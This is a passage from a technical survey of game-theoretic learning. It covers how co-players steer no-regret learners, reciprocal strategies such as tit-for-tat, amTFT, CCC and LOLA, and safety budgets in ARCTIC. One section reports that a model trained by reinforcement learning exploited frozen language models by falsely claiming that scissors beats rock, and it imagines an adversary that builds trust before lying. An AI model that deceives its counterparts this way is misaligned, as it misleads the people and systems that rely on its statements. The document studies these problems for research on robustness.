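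A co-player who knows that it faces a no-regret learner can nonetheless steer it. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, showed that under mild assumptions such a co-player can earn about as much as a Stackelberg leader, simply by sticking to a commitment until the learner adapts to it. The effect on the learner depends on the game:

| Game | Co-player's best commitment | Co-player's payoff | Learner's payoff |
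|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | defect | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Stag Hunt | hunt stag | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | go straight | 1 | 1/4 |

In the Stag Hunt, a co-player that commits to cooperating teaches a no-regret learner to cooperate, and both benefit. In Chicken, the learner gives in to a co-player that commits to the aggressive action. However, the co-player may have to keep its commitment for a very long time before it benefits. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives examples of no-regret algorithms against which the co-player needs exponentially many rounds to approach the leader's payoff.

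### When a co-player can do better than commit

Some learners allow a co-player to earn more than any fixed commitment would. These are "mean-based" learners, which nearly always play the action with the highest total payoff so far, and they include multiplicative weights and other popular algorithms. Deng and colleagues give an example similar to this one, with the co-player's payoff listed first:

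| | Learner plays left | Learner plays middle | Learner plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-player plays top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Co-player plays bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

A co-player who commits to a fixed mixture can't earn more than 0. If it plays bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is middle, and the co-player loses 2. If it plays bottom half the time or less, no column gives it a positive average payoff.

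Now suppose the co-player plays top for 500 rounds and bottom for the next 500. During the first half, the learner finds that left scores best and earns about 5 points with it. After the switch, left loses 1 point per round, so within about five rounds its total drops below right's total of 0. Middle is now the best reply, but it would have lost 500 points in the first half and would take the whole second half to recover them. The learner therefore plays right almost until the end, and the co-player collects 2 points per round, or about 990 in total.

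The learner ends up with roughly 0 points, which is its safety value. Its no-regret guarantee holds because no single action would have done better over the whole match. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) describes an earlier result with the same kind of manipulation in an auction, where a seller who varies the auction over time takes the entire surplus of a bidder that uses such an algorithm.

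A stronger property, no swap regret, prevents this. Swap regret measures how much the learner could have gained by replacing one action with another in only the rounds where it played the first. In the example, replacing right with middle would have earned about 495 points, so the learner has high swap regret. Deng and colleagues proved that against a learner with no swap regret, the co-player's average can't stay above the leader's payoff. In the rounds where the learner plays a given action, that action must be close to a best response to the co-player's average play in those rounds. Each group of rounds is then like a Stackelberg game, in which the co-player can earn no more than a leader would.

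A no-regret learner with only two actions also has no swap regret. The payoffs in the table for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken are therefore the most a co-player can get against any no-regret learner in those games. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any algorithm without low swap regret, there is some game in which a strategic co-player can beat the leader's payoff by a constant amount per round.

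Learners with no swap regret can still be exploited in DiGiovanni and Tewari's sense, although researchers call them "non-manipulable". A bully who always goes straight in Chicken is making a Stackelberg commitment, so a learner with no swap regret still swerves and the bully gets 1 per round.

The protection can also take effect slowly or require a lot of computation. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the co-player's advantage may disappear very slowly, and that games with private information or several stages require stronger conditions. Minimising the fullest version of swap regret is intractable in such games, but *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) describes efficient algorithms for a weaker version, profile swap regret. With more than two players, a fast algorithm that works in every game may not exist. *Non-manipulability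 and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) shows that if a fast algorithm could achieve non-manipulability in every game, there would also be a fast way to approximate Nash equilibria in two-player games, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

### No single best learner

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues asked which algorithm a learner should commit to if it knows its own payoffs but not its co-player's. They assume that each co-player responds in the way that is best for itself, and they call an algorithm Pareto-optimal if no other does at least as well against every possible co-player and clearly better against some. Every algorithm with no swap regret is Pareto-optimal, but in some games multiplicative weights and several other standard no-regret algorithms are not.

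However, there are infinitely many Pareto-optimal algorithms, and in some contract problems both sides earn more when the learner uses an algorithm that its co-player can manipulate. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that designers start with the outcomes that a learner with no swap regret would allow, then add others that might benefit the learner. This still requires some idea of what the co-player wants.

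Policy regret, unlike ordinary regret, counts the cooperation that a different strategy might have encouraged. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) propose repeated policy regret, a version for repeated games which lets every player respond to the changed history. In their experiments, learners that minimised it reached more cooperative outcomes with higher payoffs in games such as the Stag Hunt. Repeated policy regret is harder to minimise because each player's memory makes the problem non-convex, so a method that improves its strategy in small steps can get stuck at a poor solution. One of their algorithms therefore minimises a simpler approximation, and another works only if the co-players change their strategies slowly.

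## Reciprocal strategies in sequential social dilemmas and the opponents they do not cover

In a repeated matrix game, an agent can punish a co-player in the next round by choosing a different action. In a Markov game, the agent has to learn separate policies for cooperating and punishing, and recognise from a sequence of moves which of the two its co-player is following.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

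Leibo and colleagues built two sequential social dilemmas on a grid. In Gathering, two players collect apples, which are worth 1 each and grow back after a delay. Each player can fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a set number of steps. A hit earns no reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are within that distance.

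Each player learned independently with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the Q-values used in Q-learning. After 40 million steps of Gathering, players fired more often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed a rival for longer. In Wolfpack, players hunted together more when the group reward or the capture distance was larger.

Leibo and colleagues then treated the policies from peaceful settings as cooperators and those from aggressive settings as defectors, played them against each other, and entered the average payoffs in a two-by-two table. Most of the Gathering settings that qualified as social dilemmas turned out to be Prisoner's Dilemmas, while Wolfpack produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, Stag Hunts and games of Chicken. The tables don't show how hard each policy is to learn. Larger networks made players more aggressive in Gathering, where it takes skill to aim at a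 moving rival, but more cooperative in Wolfpack, where it takes skill to coordinate a hunt.

The tables also cover only the policies used to build them. An adversarial co-player may not behave like a trained defector, which fires to get apples. An agent's payoff against the trained defector is therefore only an upper bound on its worst-case payoff, which could be much lower.

### The case for reciprocity

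Independent learners can end up defecting even when both would gain from cooperating. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained two learners on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each could remember the previous round, so strategies that sustain cooperation were available to both, but they cooperated reliably only when the temptation payoff was lowered so far that the game was no longer a dilemma.

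Lerer and Peysakhovich's remedy is to build reciprocity into the agent, modeled on tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous action. They want an agent that is simple to understand, begins by cooperating, tries to avoid exploitation, and returns to cooperation after a conflict. A co-player that understands such an agent has no reason to cheat it, except in a round it knows to be the last. In the Prisoner's Dilemma defined earlier, a co-player that defects once against tit-for-tat and then cooperates earns 1 and then 0, whereas cooperating twice would have earned 3/2. One that defects in every round earns 1 and then 1/4 per round.

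A reciprocal strategy is all the protection the agent needs if its co-players pursue their own interest and understand what serves it. The agent also gets the gains from cooperation that a maximin player gives up.

### A bound for tit-for-tat

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat also protects the agent from a co-player that ignores its own payoff. The table compares the agent's payoff in each kind of round with v = 1/4.

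| Agent | Co-player | Agent's payoff minus v | Agent's next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | +1/2 | cooperate |
| cooperates | defects | −1/4 | defect |
| defects | defects | 0 | defect |
| defects | cooperates | +3/4 | cooperate |

The agent earns less than v only when it cooperates and the co-player defects, which loses it 1/4. It then defects until the co-player cooperates against a defection, which earns the agent 3/4 more than v. The agent therefore gains at least 3/4 between any two losses, and after a second loss it is still at least 1/4 ahead of the maximin total. **The agent's total payoff never falls more than 1/4 below the maximin total, however long the match and whatever the co-player does.**

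The agent makes no random choices, so this bound holds with certainty, not only on average. It's also tighter than the bound for Safe Policy Selection, whose allowances in the same game would add up to about 1.9 points over 1,000 rounds.

The proof relies on two features of the payoffs. First, defecting is the maximin action, so the agent loses nothing while it punishes. Second, when the co-player returns to cooperation, the agent regains at least what it lost when it was exploited, which requires T + S ≥ 2P. The Stag Hunt has both features, and the same bound of 1/4 holds there. But if the sucker payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma were −1 instead of 0, the agent would lose 5/4 each time it was exploited and regain only 3/4 each time the co-player returned to cooperation. A co-player that alternated between defecting and cooperating could then push the agent's total down without limit.

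A better-known result about tit-for-tat instead concerns how far an opponent's total payoff can rise above the tit-for-tat player's. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, proved that this lead never exceeds the largest payoff difference possible in a single round if and only if the game is an exact potential game. Every symmetric game with two actions per player is an exact potential game. Ueda (2021), in *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy*, showed that in infinitely repeated exact potential games, tit-for-tat forces the two players' expected payoffs to be equal.

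A tit-for-tat player can stay close to its co-player's total payoff and still fall far below its safety value. This can happen in Chicken, which is in the class. A co-player who always goes straight gets 1 in the first round, while the tit-for-tat player gets 1/4. From then on both go straight and get 0. The co-player's lead stays at 3/4, but the tit-for-tat player falls another 1/4 below its safety value in each of these rounds. A tit-for-tat player can also fall steadily behind while still getting its safety value. Duersch and colleagues give a three-action game in which an opponent who cycles through the actions gains 8 points on a tit-for-tat player every three rounds. The tit-for-tat player gets 0 in each of those rounds, which is exactly its safety value.

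### What goes wrong over many steps

The proof breaks down in several ways when cooperation and defection become policies.

An agent that needs k rounds to notice what its co-player did retaliates late, copying the action from k rounds ago. It is in effect playing k interleaved matches of tit-for-tat. Each match can fall 1/4 below its maximin total, so the agent's overall total can fall k/4 below maximin. With a delay of 100 steps, that is 25 points, which is tolerable in a match of 10,000 steps but not in one of 200. In Gathering, a player who has just been knocked out can't retaliate at all until it returns.

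The damage may also be permanent. A Prisoner's Dilemma could have a rule that after the first defection against a cooperator, both players get 0 in every later round. An agent that always defects never gives its co-player the chance to defect against a cooperator, so v is still 1/4 per round. Tit-for-tat cooperates in round 1, and if the co-player defects, the agent gets nothing for the rest of the match and falls 250 points short of v over 1,000 rounds. An adversarial co-player would do this, but a self-interested one would not, since it would give up 3/4 per round for a single payoff of 1.

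Finally, the policy that punishes the co-player may not protect the agent. In Chicken, going straight punishes a bully, which DiGiovanni and Tewari's non-exploitability criterion requires, but swerving is the safe action. Designers who can't compute a maximin policy for a large game usually train two selfish learners against each other and use the result as the punishing policy. At best this yields an equilibrium strategy, which can guarantee less than v, as in Aumann's game.

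### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

Lerer and Peysakhovich's algorithm, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), deals with the problem of recognising defection. Before the match, the designer trains two pairs of policies by self-play. In one pair each player receives its own reward, which produces the defecting policy. In the other each player receives the sum of both rewards, which produces the cooperative policy. The agent then plays a single game against an unknown co-player:

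1. It starts with the cooperative policy and a debit of zero.
2. When the co-player's action differs from the one that the cooperative policy recommends, the agent simulates two sets of games. One begins with the actual action and the other with the recommended one, and both continue cooperatively. The difference in the co-player's average reward is its estimated gain from the deviation, and the agent adds this to the debit.
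3. If the debit exceeds a threshold, the agent works out how many steps of punishment, k, would cost the co-player more than α times the debit, where α is greater than 1.
4. It follows the defecting policy for k steps, resets the debit to zero and goes back to cooperating.

Because the debit measures gains, the agent tolerates a co-player that cooperates in an unfamiliar way. Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that even a co-player who knows everything about the agent does best by cooperating whenever the agent is cooperating. The theorem assumes exact policies and values, a defecting policy that is a best response to itself even for a limited time, and a large enough difference between the payoffs from cooperation and defection. It concerns the co-player's incentives and does not guarantee the agent a minimum payoff.

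The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows how low that minimum can be. With α = 1.5, a threshold of zero and no discounting, cheating once raises the co-player's payoff by 1/4 and each round of punishment lowers it by 1/2, so one round of punishment is enough. The agent then cooperates again, whatever the co-player did during the punishment. If the co-player always defects, the agent therefore cooperates every other round. The co-player averages 5/8, less than the 3/4 it would get by cooperating, so the theorem holds. But the agent averages only 1/8, half its safety value. After 1,000 rounds it is 125 points below the maximin total, while ordinary tit-for-tat would be 1/4 of a point below.

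Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge in a footnote that in an infinite game the agent is exploited infinitely often, and they suggest raising α after every punishment. If each punishment were twice as long as the last, a permanent defector could exploit the agent only ten times in 1,000 rounds, for a total loss of 2.5 points. Roman and colleagues' ARCTIC uses a loss budget to limit the damage instead.

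The researchers tested amTFT in two games. In Coins, two players of different colours move around a 5×5 board picking up coins. Any coin earns 1, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2. The second game is a version of the video game Pong in which scoring a point earns 1 and costs the opponent 2, so the best joint plan is to hit the ball gently back and forth. They trained 100 pairs of agents for Coins and 18 for Pong, and averaged 1,000 games for each pairing of strategies. In Coins, the row player's average total was:

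| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against amTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| Defector | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| amTFT | 69 | −14 | 63 |

A co-player facing amTFT earns 65 by cooperating and 32 by defecting, so it has no incentive to exploit amTFT. A simpler strategy switched to permanent defection after any departure from its own cooperative policy. It scored 2 against a copy of itself, no better than two defectors, because it treated harmless differences in style as cheating.

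Against the defector, amTFT earned −14, whereas defecting would have earned 2. Lerer and Peysakhovich call this difference of −16 the strategy's "safety" score, but it measures the loss against one trained opponent, not the worst-case distance from v. They also trained a new learner against a fixed amTFT agent in Coins. It learned to cooperate, whereas learners facing an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it. This is better evidence because the learner could search for weaknesses, but it was trained to increase its own reward. No opponent in these tests was trained to minimize amTFT's payoff.

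### Judging a co-player by results

amTFT must see the co-player's actions and run expensive simulations. The same two researchers offered a cheaper method, consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC), in which the agent looks only at its own rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, use the same two kinds of trained policy and set a threshold

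(1 − α) × (average reward when both cooperate) + α × (average reward when the agent cooperates and the co-player defects),

where α, between 0 and 1, now stands for leniency. The agent cooperates while its average reward so far is above the threshold and otherwise follows the defecting policy. In practice it computes a separate threshold for each time step from simulated games, with some slack for bad luck.

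In the Prisoner's Dilemma with α = 1/2, the agent cooperates after the first round only if it has averaged more than the threshold of 3/8, which is well above the safety value v = 0.25. It risks past gains, much as RWYWE does, and plays the maximin action when it has none. Its total therefore can't fall more than 1/4 below the maximin total. But making the agent more lenient can remove this protection. With α = 0.8, the threshold drops to 0.15, and a permanent defector can hold the agent's average there, below v.

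The general theorem is weaker. It establishes that in the long run a cooperative co-player brings both players the payoffs of mutual cooperation, and that a co-player who keeps the agent below its threshold earns no more than it would from mutual defection. The proof assumes that long-run average rewards don't depend on where the game starts, which rules out permanent damage like that in the ruined Prisoner's Dilemma. **Peysakhovich and Lerer state that CCC secures at least the mutual-defection payoff against a co-player that learns to best-respond, but gives no general guarantee against adversaries.** They leave robustness against agents that actively destroy value to future work.

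The main test of CCC was a game called Fishery, in which two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish are worth 1, but if left alone they swim to the other side and mature, becoming worth 3 to the other agent. CCC agents, judging only by their own catch, cooperated with cooperators and soon stopped cooperating with defectors.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also compared CCC with amTFT in Pong and in a riskier version, where a player who concedes a point loses 20 points with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, so the expected loss is still 2 points. "Loss to a defector" below is how much less the agent earns against a trained defector than another defector would. "Reward for cooperating" is how much more a co-player earns by always cooperating with the agent than by always defecting.

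| Game | Agent | Loss to a defector | Reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Cooperator | 18.4 | −12.3 |
| Pong | CCC | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Pong | amTFT | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong | Cooperator | 23.6 | −12.8 |
| Risky Pong | CCC | 12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong | amTFT | 3.1 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, CCC did as well as amTFT with less computation. In the risky version, games of 1,000 steps were too short for CCC to distinguish defection from bad luck. Co-players therefore lost their incentive to cooperate, and even a merely self-interested one could exploit the agent by defecting. amTFT did better because it evaluates an action's expected consequences as soon as the co-player takes it.

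### Learning to influence the other learner

Another line of research tries to make reciprocity emerge from learning. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced LOLA, in which the agent takes into account how its own policy will change what its opponent learns. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two policies. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected return against the opponent's current policy. A LOLA agent increases

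V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇_θ₂ V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Here Δθ₂ is the step that the opponent would take if it followed the gradient of its own return, with step size η. Since this step depends on θ₁, the agent can choose a policy that teaches the opponent to cooperate. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two LOLA agents arrived at tit-for-tat, while two ordinary learners settled on defection. LOLA also had the highest average return in a round-robin tournament of learning algorithms. Foerster and colleagues found that an opponent couldn't gain by modelling LOLA's learning in the same way. They tested this robustness against gradient-based learners trained to increase their own return.

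LOLA assumes that its opponent is a simple gradient learner. *COLA* (2022), a paper on one of LOLA's successors, points out that this assumption is wrong for any other opponent, including another LOLA agent. *LOQA* (2024) describes several variants that address this inconsistency or make learning more stable. The agent can't influence an opponent that has stopped learning, and an opponent that wants to hurt the agent follows a different gradient from the one in LOLA's formula.

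In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to estimate from recent observations how cooperative an opponent is. The agent then responded with a blend of its two trained policies that was slightly more cooperative than that estimate. Against an opponent that switched between full cooperation and full defection, the agent earned more than an unconditional cooperator would have. Detection became less accurate when the opponent switched quickly, so an adversary who knew the method would switch quickly.

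### Language models that learn to reciprocate

Language models learn from human text and often start out more cooperative than an untrained network, but reinforcement learning can remove this tendency. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families by self-play in three social dilemmas, rewarding each model for its own payoff. All of the models converged to greedy play.

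Besides the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the experiments used two bargaining games. In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange one message each and then state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Both do best over time by telling the truth and giving all the coins to whoever values them more. In the other game, Split No-Comm, the players divide three kinds of item, can see each other's values, and exchange no messages.

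To teach reciprocity, Piche and colleagues adapted an existing algorithm, Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the average alternative. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment uses

A₁(t) + c × A₂(t) × (discounted sum of A₁ over earlier rounds),

where A₂ is the other player's advantage and c sets the strength of the extra term. If the agent has done well so far, this term reinforces actions that help the other player. If it has done badly, the term reinforces actions that hurt the other player. The agent also practises against stored earlier versions of itself. Training requires access to the other player's rewards, but the finished agent doesn't.

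The table gives average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split for models based on Qwen-2.5-7B, with eight training runs for each method.

| Agent | Against its own kind | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Greedy (trained on its own reward) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

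Piche and colleagues evaluate robustness by experiment and offer no worst-case guarantee, which they say is not straightforward to define in general-sum games. However, the maximin value is a suitable benchmark and is easy to find in these games. A player who always asks for all ten coins gets at least five, whatever the other player says or does, and an opponent who also asks for all ten can limit any player to five. Each player has the winning hand half the time, so v = 5 × (10 + 1)/2 = 27.5, which is the greedy payoff. By the same argument, v is 82.5 in Split No-Comm. Against the greedy agent, Advantage Alignment fell short of these values by 1.3 per round in Trust-and-Split and 0.5 in Split No-Comm. It is harder to find the opponent that would do the most damage to a language model.

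The researchers made a start on this by freezing a model and training a new one to earn as much as possible against it. They first targeted GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano, two OpenAI models from 2025, both set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the new model began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B. For example, it claimed that scissors beats rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. The same trick worked on GPT-5 nano, though the researchers could afford only one training run against it. A new model trained against the frozen Advantage Alignment agents found no way to exploit them and learned to cooperate.

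This is good evidence of robustness against an exploitative co-player, at least one with the same resources. But the challenger was rewarded for its own coins, whereas an adversarial challenger would be rewarded for reducing the agent's coins. It might gain by building up trust and then lying about its hand in the rounds where the lie would lose the agent the most coins.

The training is also unreliable. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended with greedy agents, and all three runs that used the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down into malformed output. A designer would have to test each trained agent rather than rely on the method's average results.

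### Penalising exploitability during training

In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) put resistance to exploitation into the training objective. The method, SEPO, maximises

payoff − λ₁ × exploitability − λ₂ × collusion − λ₃ × harm to others,

with weights λ that depend on the game. The exploitability term has a narrower meaning than exploitability as defined earlier. It is the average amount by which a fixed pool of hostile strategies outperforms a fair-play benchmark against the agent. Arumugam and colleagues say plainly that it estimates the advantage of that pool and not the true worst case.

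The pools are very small. The Prisoner's Dilemma pool has one player who always defects and one who alternates between cooperating and defecting. The single-item bargaining pool has players who always demand 70% or 80% of the total, and the Kuhn poker pool has a near-equilibrium player and one who always bets.

They trained two small language models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5-4B, first to imitate scripted strategies and then with SEPO. These are some of the resulting pool advantages, where lower is better and units differ between games:

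| Game | Model | Original model | After imitation | After SEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Qwen | 5.000 | 3.125 | 1.250 |
| Multi-item bargaining | Gemma | 0.063 | 6.031 | 0.141 |
| Multi-item bargaining | Qwen | 0.781 | 1.719 | 2.031 |
| Kuhn poker | Gemma | 0.211 | 0 | 0 |
| Kuhn poker | Qwen | 0.705 | 0.347 | 0 |

SEPO ended with a lower pool advantage than the original model in five of the ten combinations of model and game, the same in one and a higher one in four. Much of its benefit in bargaining came from correcting Gemma's tendency to concede too readily, which Gemma had learned in the imitation stage. The zero for Qwen in Kuhn poker comes from a version saved partway through training. By the end of training the figure had risen to 0.847, worse than where the model started.

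It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the penalty. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same game and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Arumugam and colleagues explain that a penalty that is the same for every attempt cancels out, and say they avoid this by measuring exploitability separately for each attempt. But the algorithm as printed subtracts the same penalty from every attempt, so the penalty would have no effect. The gains could then come just from training against opponents that retaliate, such as tit-for-tat.

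Even a pool advantage of zero guarantees little. SEPO's zeros in Kuhn poker were measured against two fixed players. One plays near equilibrium and doesn't adjust to its opponent's mistakes. The other always bets, so it can't punish a model that calls too often, whereas an opponent who bet only with strong cards could. A much stronger test was possible, because the game is small enough that a program could estimate how often the model takes each action in each situation and compute the best response exactly, as CS-RNR does for its own candidate strategies in a larger game.

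## Cooperating in a social dilemma with a guaranteed minimum

Reciprocal strategies give a co-player a reason to cooperate, but they usually don't guarantee the agent a minimum payoff if the co-player defects anyway. In *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2019) designed a learner for symmetric games that punishes each defection just enough to make it unprofitable, so selfish learners learn to cooperate. But a co-player willing to accept the punishment can exploit the agent repeatedly, as with approximate Markov tit-for-tat.

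In 2021, Roman and colleagues observed that most research on social dilemmas adapts tit-for-tat to cope with adversaries, and they proposed an algorithm meant to guarantee safety. They called it ARCTIC, for Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation, where "risk capital" means a loss budget. In a social dilemma where defecting is the safe action, an agent that refuses to risk anything can't be the first to cooperate. If it risks a little and the co-player reciprocates, it gets back more than it risked and can risk more next time.

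### Combining distrust and trust in one belief

An ordinary belief about a co-player doesn't depend on what the agent itself decides to do. Roman and colleagues use a more general kind, the policy-conditioned belief, which is a function that assigns a co-player strategy to every strategy the agent might choose. ARCTIC combines two of them:

- **The adversarial belief, p^A.** Whatever strategy the agent chooses, the co-player picks the reply that hurts it most. The best response to this belief is the maximin strategy.
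- **The cooperation-promoting belief, p^C.** If the agent cooperates now with probability x or more, the co-player will cooperate in later rounds with a high probability β⁺. Otherwise it will do so with a low probability β⁻. ARCTIC sets these to 1 and 0.

Both players move at the same time, so the co-player can't really react to the agent's choice within a round. The functions are just a convenient way to write "this co-player may be out to get me" and "this co-player will reward cooperation" in the same notation. The agent then believes a mixture,

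p = (1 − ε) p^A + ε p^C,

and plays a best response to it. With ε = 0 it plays safe, and with ε = 1 it trusts the co-player completely.

The best response to this mixture is ε-safe if payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Against the mixture, the agent's expected payoff is at least v, because its maximin strategy would earn at least that much. Replacing the mixture with a pure adversary changes the co-player's behaviour only with probability ε, so the agent's expected payoff falls by at most ε and is still at least v − ε.

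How much trust does the agent need before it cooperates? In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with probability α costs α/4 in the current round, whatever the co-player does. In return, p^C promises a co-player that cooperates later when it would otherwise have defected, and this is worth 3/4 per round. With the discount factor of 0.9 used in the simulations, all the later rounds of a long match count for about as much as nine undiscounted ones. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if

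α/4 ≤ ε × 9 × 3/4, which means α ≤ 27ε.

**An agent that puts a weight of just 4% on the trusting belief will cooperate outright.**

Roman and colleagues also state a more general proposition, that for any equilibrium strategy and any ε, there is an ε-safe strategy that differs from the equilibrium strategy by at most ε in each probability. This is false for the cooperative equilibrium of the Stag Hunt. A strategy within ε of always hunting stag must hunt stag with probability at least 1 − ε, so its exploitability is at least (1 − ε)/4, which is more than ε whenever ε is below 1/5. The error in the proof is that it measures the loss against a co-player that best-responds, and the best response to a stag hunter is to hunt stag. The argument for the safety of the mixture doesn't use this proposition.

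### Updating the budget

ARCTIC normally starts with ε = 0 and updates it after each round:

ε(t+1) = min( ε(t) + u(σ(t), b(t)) − v, 1 )

This is the ledger from "risk what you've won in expectation", with a ceiling of 1. The ceiling protects the agent from a co-player that builds up trust and then betrays it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each betrayal of a cooperating agent reduces the budget by 1/4, so a full budget runs out after four betrayals, even after a thousand rounds of mutual cooperation. Without a ceiling, the ledger would have grown to about 500 points in those thousand rounds, and the agent would tolerate 2,000 betrayals.

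The safety argument, however, assumes that everything at stake lies between 0 and 1, while the decision to cooperate depends on discounted payoffs over all remaining rounds, which can add up to 10, so the agent can lose more than its budget. Suppose it starts with a budget of 0.04 and x = 1. Since 0.04 is more than 1/27, it cooperates outright, and a defector takes 0.25 from it, about six times the budget. These losses don't accumulate, because an agent with an overdrawn budget defects until the co-player's gifts have covered the debt. Its total payoff can therefore never fall more than 1/4 below the maximin total. A designer who wants the exact guarantee must either divide the budget by 10 before forming the belief, or limit the agent's cooperation to what the budget can cover in the current round.

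### Growing a budget of 0.01

The direct limit is easy to work out by hand. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a strategy that cooperates with probability α has an exploitability of α/4, so a budget of k permits α = 4k. If the co-player cooperates with probability β, the budget changes in each round by

0.75β − 0.25α.

Suppose the agent starts with k = 0.01 and always cooperates with the highest probability that k allows. The co-player starts by defecting, then cooperates in each round with the agent's probability from the previous round.

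| Round | Budget | Agent's α | Co-player's β | Change in budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | +0.09 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0 | −0.09 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | +0.27 |
| 7 | 0.27 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1 | +0.73 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 1 | 1 | +0.50 |

The budget triples every two rounds, and the agent cooperates fully from round 9 on. Over 100 rounds it earns 71.05 on average, while cooperating from the start would have earned 74.25. Against a constant defector, the agent loses 0.01 in the first round. It then has nothing left to risk, so it defects for the rest of the match and loses nothing more.

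A smaller budget only delays cooperation. With k = 0.001 the agent cooperates fully from round 13, and with k = 0.0001 from round 17.

Cooperation develops more slowly in the Stag Hunt than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though it is an equilibrium of a single round of the Stag Hunt. The agent's budget changes by 0.5β + 0.5αβ − 0.25α, so it doubles only every two rounds, and an agent with k = 0.01 doesn't cooperate fully until round 13. The budget grows more slowly because, while it is small, nearly all the agent's gains come from defecting against a partner who cooperates, and the payoff for that is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma but only 3/4 in the Stag Hunt.

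Two agents do much better when both have a budget. If each starts with 0.01, they take small risks in the same rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both budgets triple every round, and the agents cooperate fully from round 4.

### The cost of safety

Roman and colleagues argue that this kind of growth makes the conflict between safety and cooperation nearly disappear in long matches. An ε-safe agent has to hold back only for a limited number of rounds at the start, so it gives up the same total payoff in a match of 1,000 rounds as in one of 100.

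Their bound assumes that the co-player's cooperation depends on what the agent did in the previous round. Let d be the extra reward that the agent gets in a round for each unit of its cooperation probability in the round before. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, d = 3/4. The cost of cooperating with a defector is P − S = 1/4, and C is the ratio of the two, here 3. The agent's probability of cooperating can then grow in each round by a factor of at most

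Φ = (1 + √(1 + 4C)) / 2,

which is 2.30 for C = 3. (For C = 1 it is the golden ratio.) An agent with ε = 0.01 has to hold back for log(1/ε)/log Φ rounds, which rounds up to six.

In the worked example, the agent held back for eight rounds, and its budget grew by an average factor of √3, or about 1.73, per round. The bound is higher because it allows an expected reward of up to v + dα(t−1) in round t, where α(t−1) is the agent's cooperation probability in the previous round, without subtracting the reward the agent gives up by cooperating in the current round. The bound is still a valid upper limit on what an agent could achieve, but an agent that gives up reward to cooperate can't reach it.

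The omission matters more when cooperating with a defector loses more. If the sucker payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma were −1 instead of 0, cooperating with a defector would lose 5/4, and a matching partner would still return only 3/4. A small budget would shrink to 60% of its size every two rounds, even though Φ would be 1.42, which suggests healthy growth. Φ is greater than 1 for every positive C, but a small budget grows only if C is greater than 1, meaning that the gain from a partner's cooperation, T − P, exceeds the loss from being the sucker, P − S.

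### What if the co-player sees only actions?

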